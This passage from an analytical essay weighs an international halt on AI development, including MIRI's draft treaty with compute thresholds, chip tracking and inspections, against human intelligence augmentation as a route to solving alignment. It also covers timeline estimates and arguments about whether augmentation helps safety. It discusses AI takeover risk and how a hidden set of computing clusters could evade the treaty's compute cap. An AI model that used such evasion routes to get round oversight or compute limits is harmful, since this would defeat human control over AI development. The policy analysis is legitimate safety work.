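Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued against this pessimism in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people hold back valuable technologies quite often, sometimes without a treaty. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. In the 1970s, biologists themselves paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules.

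These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence that people could stop AI everywhere for decades. Some countries refused to build nuclear reactors, and their policies worked even though many other countries built them. But a halt to superintelligence could fail if even one country built it.

Grace also lists human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. These are among the best precedents, because most countries have stayed away from them without a global treaty, even though a country might become more competitive by using them. When He Jiankui broke the norm, a Chinese court sentenced him to prison.

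The world's refusal to edit embryos is awkward for people who want to halt AI and augment humans. The firmer that refusal has been, the more hopeful they can be about a halt, but the less hopeful about the genetic methods that are supposed to make the halt worthwhile. If they overturn the norm against editing embryos, they will also have shown that a long-standing refusal to use a technology can give way once enough people see a benefit, and many people already see benefits in AI.

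The two halves of the plan don't strictly contradict each other. Governments could decide that one technology is worth its risks and the other isn't, and they could allow embryo editing under licence while still banning cloning. But advocates would need to explain, in the same few years, why the public should relax one taboo while creating another.

Holding back on genetics has also meant giving up less than holding back on AI would. Avoiding human cloning has not required anyone to give up an $81 billion share offering. A country that edited embryos today would wait about twenty years for its first unusually able workers, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within weeks.

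### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues think their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. The United States and China would lead, other countries would join later, and a new technical body would do most of the monitoring.

The draft relies mainly on tracking chips, because they are physical objects made by very few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, while intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones, partly by checking supply records and electricity use.

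The rules on training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Below 10^22, nobody would need permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, developers would have to report their code and data and get approval, and inspectors could pause the work.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal. For further training of an existing model, the limit would be 10^23.

The upper limit is a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposes. Some existing models already exceed this limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using such models but couldn't train new ones on that scale.

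The draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed would do about 2 × 10^23 in a year. Someone cheating with one hidden cluster of this size would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but a hundred such clusters could do it in less than three weeks if they could share the work efficiently. The draft therefore also restricts research on training AI across scattered machines.

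The draft's other research restrictions are meant to keep better training methods from eroding its limits. If methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, somebody could legally train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 after about a year and a half. The draft would therefore restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing narrow systems for uses like medical diagnosis.

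Research is much harder to police than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could do it. MIRI's draft includes interviews and protections for whistleblowers, who could report in confidence. MIRI also cites a programme that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work as an alternative to building weapons. These measures would probably catch a project that needed hundreds of people. They would be far less reliable against a few researchers with a good idea, although those researchers would still need chips to test it at scale.

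A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection at short notice. A council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. But each would also use its own intelligence agencies to watch for cheating. Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft permits narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence, though this threat is less credible against a nuclear power than against a small country.

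The treaty would have serious drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would exploit the controls, though they think the risk is greater at present. They acknowledge that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and mentions a near miss with AI as one event that could create the will.

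### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The statement doesn't commit anybody to using them, but it is striking that the request came from people whose jobs depend on the AI race.

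In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that American law should require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with almost the same access as employees. It also proposed that governments should be able to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

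The most novel proposal is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

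Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these measures would achieve. He estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The measure delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts, Anthropic can use what its researchers have learned in the meantime, so it should recover most of the lost time.

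The 14-day wait would do more, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. It would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about 2 weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches a similar result for superintelligence, estimating a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. It uses the same group's forecasting model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

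Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". These proposals would fall well short of that, and critics have been scathing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop rather than slow down a little.

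OpenAI's leaders have suggested a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The delay could last many years if a strict, independent judge had to approve the safeguards, but there might be no delay if the companies judged their own.

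Governments have made less progress than the companies' essays might suggest. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty gradually includes secure channels between officials at an early stage. Later, the two countries would notify each other of major training runs, test ways of checking compliance, and finally negotiate limits.

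### Days, months and decades

| Measure | Who has to take part | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | One company | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | The leading companies | 2–5 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | The leading companies, probably by law | 2–5 months |
| Pause all frontier development in the United States | The US government | About 6 months, until a Chinese company catches up |
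| Pause in the United States and China only | Both governments | A couple of years, until somebody else catches up |
| Enforce a worldwide halt | Nearly every country able to build advanced AI | Potentially decades |

The first three estimates come from a detailed model of AI progress, which may be wrong, while the last three are rough judgements by Scher and colleagues. The estimates also measure different things. A waiting period postpones a milestone, but a national pause lasts only until a rival catches up, and no one knows how much longer the rival would then need to build superintelligence.

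Longer delays appear to require broader cooperation. One company can delay AI by days, and rules for the leading companies can delay it by months. Anything longer requires a deal between the United States and China, and a delay of decades requires a deal that nearly everyone obeys. Only a worldwide halt could allow enough time for children to be born and grow up.

Short delays may still help bring about longer ones. Lifland wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing, he would want the companies to resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need China's help with a global treaty.

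A treaty would also have to last. Under MIRI's draft, a country can withdraw with 12 months' notice, and all members review the agreement every three years. For illustration, if the treaty had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of surviving for 30 years (0.97^30). If the annual chance of collapse were 1%, its chance of surviving that long would be about 74%.

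## How long augmentation would take

The most common objection to augmentation is that it is too slow. One critic, in an online discussion with Benson-Tilsen, argues that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for another 20 to 25 years, so if AGI arrives within 15 years, the child will still be at school. Benson-Tilsen thinks the child could be doing research in 15 to 20 years, because von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20. He accepts that genetic methods would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but disagrees about how likely that is and about whether anyone has a faster method.

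### Methods for adults

Augmenting adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, finish school and learn a field. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on a method for adults if he thought it could give a large gain within a couple of decades. If a government started a project to augment adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he would probably leave genetics to join it.

Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too, mainly because the experiments are slow. Geneticists can compare hundreds of thousands of people who are already alive, but someone who invents a brain treatment has to give it to a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for one result. The volunteer may need years to develop the new ways of thinking that the treatment makes possible, so a short trial could miss a real effect. Animal tests can help show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it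 would make a person better at original science. If researchers needed ten attempts, one after another, and each took two years, discovery alone would take 20 years.

Several attempts could run at once with enough money, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it will come, because he sees no large market for methods of augmenting adults. That seems too pessimistic about brain-computer interfaces, since Merge Labs alone has raised $252 million. But these interfaces also take a long time to develop. Neuralink took ten years from its founding to reach a pivotal trial, with a device that has about 1,000 electrodes and is meant for people who are paralysed. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major gain would take a million connections, which would require three tenfold increases, and he expects each to take several years.

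The table's dates for brain-computer interfaces assume that each tenfold increase takes 3 to 5 years and that trials in healthy people take 5 to 10 years. These figures are illustrative.

| Route | Development | Trials and approval | Growing up and learning | First researchers | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs and stimulation | None | None | None | Now | No lasting gain in general intelligence shown |
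| New drugs or gene editing for adults | Unknown, perhaps decades | Often about 10 years | Months to years | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 9–15 years | 5–10 years | Months to years | 2040–2051 | Unknown |
| Embryo selection | None | None in the United States | 20–25 years | 2047–2052 | A few IQ points |
| Strong germline methods | 5–10 years, if well funded | Not counted | 20–25 years | 2051–2061 | Perhaps 40–50 IQ points |

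The dates for brain interfaces look better than those for germline engineering, but they depend on somebody also working out what to connect to the brain, which could take much longer than adding electrodes.

### The germline schedule

Benson-Tilsen guesses that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, biologists could plausibly develop a strong germline method in 5 to 10 years. The first augmented researchers would then start work between 2051 (2026 + 5 + 20) and 2061 (2026 + 10 + 25), or about five years earlier if they started as young as von Neumann. But this schedule assumes the money is available today and leaves no time for safety trials, changes in the law or pregnancy.

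The researchers would also need time to solve alignment. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen models alignment as ten stages of research that have to happen in order and take two years each on average, which adds about 20 years.

| Forecast | AI arrives | Delay needed for the first researchers to start | Delay needed for 20 years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 24–34 years | 44–54 years |
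| Erdil, quoted by Patel, full automation | 2040 | 11–21 years | 31–41 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert on AGI | 2050 | 1–11 years | 21–31 years |

The plan requires at least two decades of delay even if the latest of these forecasts is right, and a halt longer than most people's careers if the earliest is right.

### The value of starting sooner

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody knows when AI will arrive, so it makes little sense to compare the plan with a single date. Suppose a plan that would have made the world safe in 50 years is sped up to take 40. The speedup saves everyone if AI would have arrived between year 40 and year 50, and otherwise makes no difference. Its value is therefore the probability that AI arrives in that window.

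If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, the window from year 40 to year 50 accounts for about 5 percentage points of risk (0.95^40 − 0.95^50). At 10% a year, which gives AI an even chance of arriving within seven years, the window accounts for about 1 point. Each percentage point of the risk of losing everyone equals an expected loss of 80 million of the 8 billion people alive.

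The length of the research is uncertain as well, so the full calculation averages over it:

gain = ∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

Here F is the probability that AI has arrived by a given year, s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later dates at which the augmentation method could be ready, and f(t) is the probability density for the plan finishing t years after the method is ready. Benson-Tilsen sets f to zero for the first 20 years, while the children grow up, and then adds the ten research stages. Under this model, the augmented researchers have about a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years of the method's arrival. He admits the model is arguably optimistic.

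The next table compares having the method ready in 5 years with having it ready in 10. The gain in the 5% row is Benson-Tilsen's own figure, and the rest of the table comes from the same formula.

| Chance of AI each year | Even chance of AI within | Plan finishes first, method ready in 5 years | Plan finishes first, method ready in 10 years | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
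| 10% | 7 years | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% | 8% | 2.3 points |
| 3% | 23 years | 26% | 22% | 3.7 points |
| 1% | 69 years | 64% | 61% | 3.1 points |

The gain is largest in the middle of the range. If AI is very likely to come soon, almost nothing is left to save by the time the plan finishes. If AI is unlikely to come for a long time, a few years matter less because the plan will probably finish first anyway.

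These figures assume that AI would otherwise certainly kill everyone and that the augmented researchers would eventually succeed. Benson-Tilsen says that anyone who doubts either assumption should reduce the figures. If someone gave each assumption a 50% chance, a gain of 2.3 points would fall to about 0.6.

He also points out that completing the plan a year sooner helps as much as extending a halt by a year, because success depends only on whether the plan is completed before the halt ends. By this measure, money that brought a germline method forward by five years would achieve far more than the waiting periods AI companies are discussing, which would delay AI by months. But it would do so only if advanced AI did not arrive until the 2070s, whereas a delay of a few months can also help people working on alignment now.

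### How much weight to give late arrival

The forecasts at the two ends of the delay table lead to very different estimates of how much speeding up augmentation is worth. Without a deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues give AI roughly even odds of beating top experts before 2028. If the chance stayed at about 50% a year, the probability that such AI still hadn't arrived by 2051 would be about 1 in 17 million, so speeding up augmentation would be worth almost nothing.

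The expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a much longer range of dates. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving after 2065. Together these imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives in the 35 years from 2065 to 2100. If that 20% were spread evenly over those years, finishing the plan in 2071 instead of 2076 would raise the chance of finishing before AGI by 0.20 × 5/35, or about 2.9 percentage points.

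Few people are certain of either forecast. Someone who gives the early forecast 90% of the weight and the late one 10% should expect a gain of about 0.3 points, and someone who weights them equally should expect 1.4. In both cases, nearly all of the expected gain comes from the late forecast.

A positive value justifies augmentation only if it exceeds the value of other uses of the same money and people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another project would lower the risk by 0.5 points if AI came early and do nothing if it came late. Augmentation would then be the better choice for anyone who put more than about 15% weight on the late forecast.

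Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves the most if automation is 2 to 10 years away. If automation takes longer, governments and other funders have more time to notice the danger, and they may deal with it without help from augmented people. Benson-Tilsen's model leaves this out, so it may overstate how much augmentation would help if AI arrives late. A germline method on the 2051–2061 schedule would come too late even in the 2045 world.

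But Forethought notes that people can't always postpone slow work until they know they will need it. Augmentation is an extreme example, since nobody can raise the children faster to make up for a late start. Benson-Tilsen regrets not starting ten years ago, when he was working on alignment instead. He also argues that so few people work on augmentation that one more makes a big difference, and asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up augmentation. These numbers are rough, but augmentation does have far fewer people working on it than the other two fields.

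He would spend the next dollar on augmentation or a global ban on AGI before alignment research, though he calls this view controversial. His critic would give augmentation a modest share of the money as a hedge. These positions aren't very far apart while the field's budget is so small.

Benson-Tilsen gives late arrival a lot of weight because he thinks today's AI gets most of its abilities by copying what people have already worked out and written down. He says it needs far more examples than a person to learn something and is worse at forming new concepts. He also thinks AI speeds up programming more than it speeds up the ideas that AGI still requires. His claim about copying has become harder to believe since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no proof to copy. It would be reasonable to move some weight towards early arrival, but not all of it, since mathematics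 is unusually easy to check.

A halt to AI development would change the calculation more than any argument about today's models. If a treaty stopped development but had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, and AI arrived soon after a collapse, the 3% row of the table would apply. Getting the method five years earlier would then be worth 3.7 points, even to someone who expects AI in 2027 without a treaty. People who expect AI soon give some probability to late arrival mostly because governments might manage to stop AI for decades.

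Benson-Tilsen also hopes that a credible augmentation programme would make people less eager to build AGI, since they could get cures and new ideas from smarter humans instead. A critic answers that developers build AGI because they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and available sooner than a human genius. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the effect is probably not very large. He may be right that an augmentation programme would help defend a ban against people who say the world can't do without AGI, but the prospect of brilliant children in 2051 seems unlikely to persuade an AI company to close.

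### What could shorten the schedule

Money is the most obvious limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which works with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" one of three themes for special grant rounds in 2026, along with climate change and animal welfare. In an announcement, Ethan Ashkie estimated a total of $20–40 million for all of the year's rounds, with recommendations due in the autumn. Benson-Tilsen, one of several advisers on the enhancement round, put its share at $2–4 million.

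That is between a fiftieth and a five-hundredth of what he thinks a germline method would need, and the round is also open to other approaches. The money could still pay for early work, such as plans that identify the hardest steps, or research on how to put cells into the right epigenetic state. Benson-Tilsen wants applicants to say which obstacle they would remove, and he is not very interested in projects that could produce only a small gain. Fertility companies and medical researchers already work on stem cells, gene editing and the genetics of disease, and their research will help without any money from people who worry about AI.

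Doing the work in a permissive country could save some of the years spent on approval, though it would not shorten the time children take to grow up. One commenter suggested Singapore or Costa Rica, arguing that each is advanced enough for biomedical research and small enough to welcome a large investment. Costa Rica is a strange choice, since it banned IVF from 2000 until the mid-2010s. Benson-Tilsen would prefer a liberal democracy to develop the technology first, so that other countries have a good example to copy.

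AI-assisted biology has the same limit. If AI halved the 5 to 10 years of development, the first researchers would start work between about 2049 and 2056. If it produced a safe method tomorrow, they would still start between 2046 and 2051. AI could save more time on adult methods, where discovery takes up most of the schedule, but it can't make a volunteer's brain respond faster to a treatment.

Counting on this help is also a problem because AI would speed up biology most in the futures where it was improving fastest, and those futures have the least time left. *The benefit of intervening sooner* assumes, for simplicity, that the plan's progress does not depend on when AI arrives, so it leaves this problem out. Narrow biological AI would avoid it if people could develop such AI during a halt.

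### What could lengthen it

Laws in the United States and Britain currently obstruct the strongest methods, which could delay the first pregnancy by years. Benson-Tilsen expects legal obstacles to become manageable as scientists show that each part of the technology is safe, and he thinks the prospect of healthier children will give parents, companies and governments a reason to support it. Parents' wish to avoid disease is a strong motive, but regulators could easily approve a method for preventing disease and still forbid its use for intelligence.

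Even a legal method might spread slowly. After the first IVF birth in 1978, it took about 35 years for the worldwide total to reach 5 million. A new germline method could spread faster, because clinics already exist and the procedure would feel much like ordinary IVF to the parents. But the plan needs many children, because Benson-Tilsen does not expect wisdom or philosophical insight to be as easy to select for as IQ, and hopes that enough of the children will have these qualities by chance. If 1 in 10 did, and 1 in 100 of those chose to work on alignment, 10,000 children would produce 10 researchers. If it took ten years after the first birth to reach 10,000 births, most of the researchers would start in 2061 or later.

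Caution could add even more time. One commenter expects society to insist on watching a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before it allows larger changes, and guesses that a gain of even 20 or 30 IQ points is about 50 years away. The commenter expects AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. At first the commenter wrote that augmentation would "very clearly" be slower, but after Benson-Tilsen objected, changed this to "quite likely" and admitted that the 50-year figure was a wild guess.

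The guess is close to the germline schedule with a second generation added. If the method takes 5 to 10 years and each generation takes 20 to 25, the first strongly augmented researchers would start work between 2071 and 2086. If parents and regulators checked the first children at age ten, when IQ scores already predict adult scores fairly well, the dates would be 2061 to 2071. But they would miss illnesses that usually begin later. Schizophrenia, for example, most often appears in the late teens or twenties, and by then the second generation would already be at school.

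## Whether smarter people would make AI safer or more dangerous

Even if augmented people were ready in time, some of them might help build dangerous AI. Augmentation lowers the risk only if it speeds up the work of preventing dangerous AI more than the work of creating it. Benson-Tilsen explains in *HIA and X-risk part 1* why he expects augmentation to help, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists every reason he can think of why it might hurt. He doesn't believe everything on that list, but some of it worries him.

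He assumes throughout that anyone can use the method. This makes his case harder to make, because he can't answer an objection by supposing that only careful people would use it.

Helping alignment research and AI development equally would not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need another 20 years to build a dangerous superintelligence and that alignment researchers need 40 to learn how to make one safe. If augmentation doubles the speed of both, the dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, so the AI still comes first, and it comes 10 years sooner. For alignment research to finish first, augmentation would have to multiply its speed by more than twice as much as it multiplies the speed of AI development.

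### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's quickest argument for augmentation comes from *The Reversal Test* (2006), in which Bostrom and Ord suspected that many people oppose enhancement simply because it would change things, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. In one study of this bias, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3% preferred the service they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

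The test puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering human intelligence would do harm. They are claiming that today's level is a local optimum, better than any level close to it. Very few levels are local optima, so they ought to explain why today's is one.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the risk from AI and assumes that a less intelligent humanity would be no safer, which is easy to dispute. If brilliant people had been rarer over the past fifty years, companies might still be decades away from a superintelligence, and governments would have had longer to prepare. A critic who accepts this passes the test, because they no longer treat today's level of intelligence as the best one. Bostrom and Ord allow for this kind of answer. They think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass a similar test, since he objects to giving parents more control over their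 children's traits and also seems to think they already have too much.

A critic can also use Benson-Tilsen's own objection that institutions have adapted to today's level of intelligence. A sudden rise in intelligence would make it harder for tax inspectors and safety regulators to control people, and a sudden fall would leave nobody able to do the inspectors' and regulators' jobs.

Bostrom and Ord treat problems like this as transition costs. They accept that such costs can justify leaving things alone. If everyone became four inches taller, for example, people would have to replace clothes and vehicles for no obvious benefit. But Bostrom and Ord think the costs of higher intelligence would be temporary and the benefits permanent. This is a good reply to worries about school timetables and tax codes but a poor one to worries about superintelligence, because a society that loses control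 of AI during the transition may never enjoy the benefits.

Bostrom and Ord also have a second test, which is meant to account for the drawbacks of the transition itself. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and doctors can offset it with a permanent genetic enhancement. Nearly everyone would accept the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will gradually become smarter than they were before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

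In this scenario, however, intelligence rises gradually. Someone who worries that regulators will fall behind could support a slow rise but oppose a fast one. Germline methods fit that position fairly well, since the first augmented children would take two decades to grow up, which institutions could use to prepare.

Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. A wide range of intelligence is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best level, so a big enough rise could overshoot it. The test therefore supports a gain of 5 IQ points more strongly than a gain of 100. It also can't rule out Dai's worry that a small gain would make people just smart enough to cause an accident.

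### Why more ideas might favour safety

Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with enough nuclear material can make a pile that melts down, but making one that safely generates electricity takes much more understanding. He thinks the same is true of AI, so a shortage of good ideas slows progress on safety more than it slows the development of dangerous AI.

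The shortage matters more when people get only one attempt. Besides AI, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of good government, since a country can't run a hundred versions of its government for a century to see which works best.

None of this shows that augmented people would have most of their ideas about safety. To argue that they would, Benson-Tilsen relies partly on the hope that smarter developers would recognize the danger of their work. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, and he thinks they would stop if they understood that danger.

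Benson-Tilsen concedes that clever people deceive themselves, but argues that this is harder when a danger feels close and concrete. People who understand how infection works will pull their arm away from a needle they know has just been in someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus. Someone smart enough might react to an unsafe AI design in the same way. Benson-Tilsen also expects social pressure to help. AI researchers can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology, but this would be harder if the critics were plainly smarter and knew more about AI.

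Recent events give more support to the hope that smarter people would see the danger of AI than to the hope that they would stop building it. Employees and chief executives of AI companies have called for a slower pace, so they evidently see a danger, but they are still building AI. Many of them say that rivals would continue without them, and a higher IQ doesn't remove that reason.

### Large-scale training and theoretical research

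To estimate how augmentation would affect AI development, Benson-Tilsen places AI work on a spectrum. Companies at the end he calls "Red" spend enormous sums training larger systems with ideas already known to work. Theorists at the end he calls "Blue" look for new ideas about how minds could work. He thinks large-scale training is more likely to trigger an intelligence explosion at any given moment, while theoretical research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

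Extra intelligence would help the theorists most directly, because they mainly need ideas that are hard to come up with. Their work also appeals to people who like ambitious technical puzzles and prefer to work alone. Large-scale training depends more on chips, electricity and money, so smarter staff would speed it up less, but the companies doing it have the money to hire them. Benson-Tilsen points out that talented people have kept joining AI companies despite years of public warnings, and he expects many augmented children to do the same.

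The companies might also speed up before those children were old enough to work, because they feared that augmented people would replace them or shut them down. A government could react the same way if a rival country was enhancing its population and keeping the method to itself.

Alignment researchers would find it harder than AI developers to use the extra help. AI developers have many experiments to run and partly working systems to improve. A new training method can work with many existing designs, so one advance quickly leads to others, and advances in chips or neuroscience often help too. Hundreds of teams can follow up these advances separately. Alignment has fewer such starting points, since much of its progress comes from ruling approaches out. Benson-Tilsen also thinks alignment takes more patience, humility and suspicion of one's own ideas, which IQ predicts less well than it predicts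 technical skill.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose augmented people think three times as fast but everything else takes as long as before. If hard thinking takes up a share p of a job's time, the whole job gets done 1 / (1 − p + p/3) times as fast. The shares in this table are invented, but they roughly follow Benson-Tilsen's ranking.

| Work | Share that is hard thinking | Overall speed-up |
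|---|---|---|
| Theoretical AI research | 90% | 2.5 times |
| Alignment research | 80% | 2.1 times |
| Large-scale training | 50% | 1.5 times |
| Persuading the public and passing laws | 20% | 1.15 times |

With these numbers, alignment gains on large-scale training but falls further behind theoretical research. Nobody has measured the actual shares, and different ones could easily reverse the order.

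The effect on AI safety also depends on how strong the augmentation is and how many people use it. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI development can use large numbers of fairly smart people, whereas alignment benefits mainly from extremely smart ones. If everyone gained half a standard deviation, there would be about 3 times as many people with IQs above 130 and about 12 times as many above 175. If instead one person in a thousand gained 3 standard deviations, there would be only 4% more people above 130 but about 80 times as many above 175. So if Benson-Tilsen is right about the two fields, a strong method with few users would favour alignment much more than a weak method that everyone used, but theoretical AI research would also benefit from those few users.

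Human researchers may no longer matter by the 2050s, when the first people from a strong germline method could start work. If no one has slowed AI by then, machines may be doing most of the research, in which case a few thousand brilliant humans would do little to make AI safer or more dangerous. They would matter far more during a halt, when large-scale training would be illegal and progress would depend on people with new ideas.

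### Laws, persuasion and escape

Theoretical research is also the part of AI development that would be hardest to halt. Inspectors can track chips and electricity, but a theorist needs only an ordinary computer and some people to talk to. Regulators would even struggle to define what they were banning, since a paper on how the brain learns might turn out to show how to build AGI.

Better theory would also weaken any cap on computing power sooner. At the rate of improvement Aguirre cites, the computing power needed for a given result falls a hundredfold in about five years. If theorists worked twice as fast, that would take two and a half years.

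Augmentation would speed up lawmaking less than AI research. Benson-Tilsen says people already know how to explain the danger from AI, but that explaining it takes a lot of work. Politicians then need time to absorb the explanation, deal with other crises and negotiate. Most of them are already alive and would never receive much augmentation. In the example above, if theorists needed 20 years to make AGI possible and governments needed 15 to ban it, the ban would come in time. After augmentation, theorists would need 8 years and governments 13, so the ban would come too late.

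He expects a threshold, as there is with tax evasion or pirated films. Authorities can tolerate a certain number of offenders, but enforcement may fail altogether if offenders become much more capable than the people chasing them.

Early users of augmentation may also be unusually willing to break rules. If most countries disapproved of editing embryos for intelligence, the parents and governments that went ahead would be those who cared least about international opinion, and they might ignore a ban on AI for the same reason. A bitter public dispute over augmentation could distract governments from AI. If it led people to persecute augmented children, some of those children might grow up with little loyalty to everyone else.

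These objections are strongest against augmentation without a halt. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, governments have to be persuaded before the augmented children grow up, so slow politics would be a problem even without augmentation. Smarter inspectors could also help enforce the halt. But the halt would still have to hold through a period when some of the smartest people in history could work on AI theory in private.

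Benson-Tilsen has a general answer to such objections. If society directs its smartest people into building AGI, that is already a major source of danger, and fixing it is a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He suspects, for example, that some gifted children turn to AI because they were bullied or bored at school and wanted an ambitious project that needed nobody else's permission. With more peers of similar ability, they might prefer to do science with other people. He admits that this is speculative and might apply to 4% of AI researchers or to 40%. His answer also has a timing problem, because augmented people would enter the job market before they had fixed the way society directs its smartest people.

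### Millions of very intelligent people

Wei Dai argued for augmentation in 2011 but has since found a reason to doubt it. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai points out how few people with IQs above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago, Dai writes, one could say that they had never thought about the subject, but that is no longer believable. If strategic competence, the ability to recognise what matters most and act on it, depends so little on intelligence, augmentation would do little to improve the ability humanity most lacks, and might create harder strategic problems.

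Another commenter objected that Dai's figure of 11 million such people is too high, because it assumes the worldwide average IQ is 100, when test publishers set 100 as the average for rich countries. Dai then asked several chatbots for better estimates and got answers from 1 million to 7.5 million. The data for many countries are poor, but Dai's argument works about as well with any of these numbers.

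Even if only a small share of very intelligent people work on AI safety, intelligence may still make people more likely to do so. Benson-Tilsen has used a rough figure of 3,000 people working on AI safety. If only 300 of them had IQs above 145, that would be 1 in 37,000 people at that level, compared with about 1 in 3 million of everyone else. Very intelligent people would then be about 80 times as likely to work in the field. Some of this gap reflects the technical skill that the jobs require. It is more worrying that far more very intelligent people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe.

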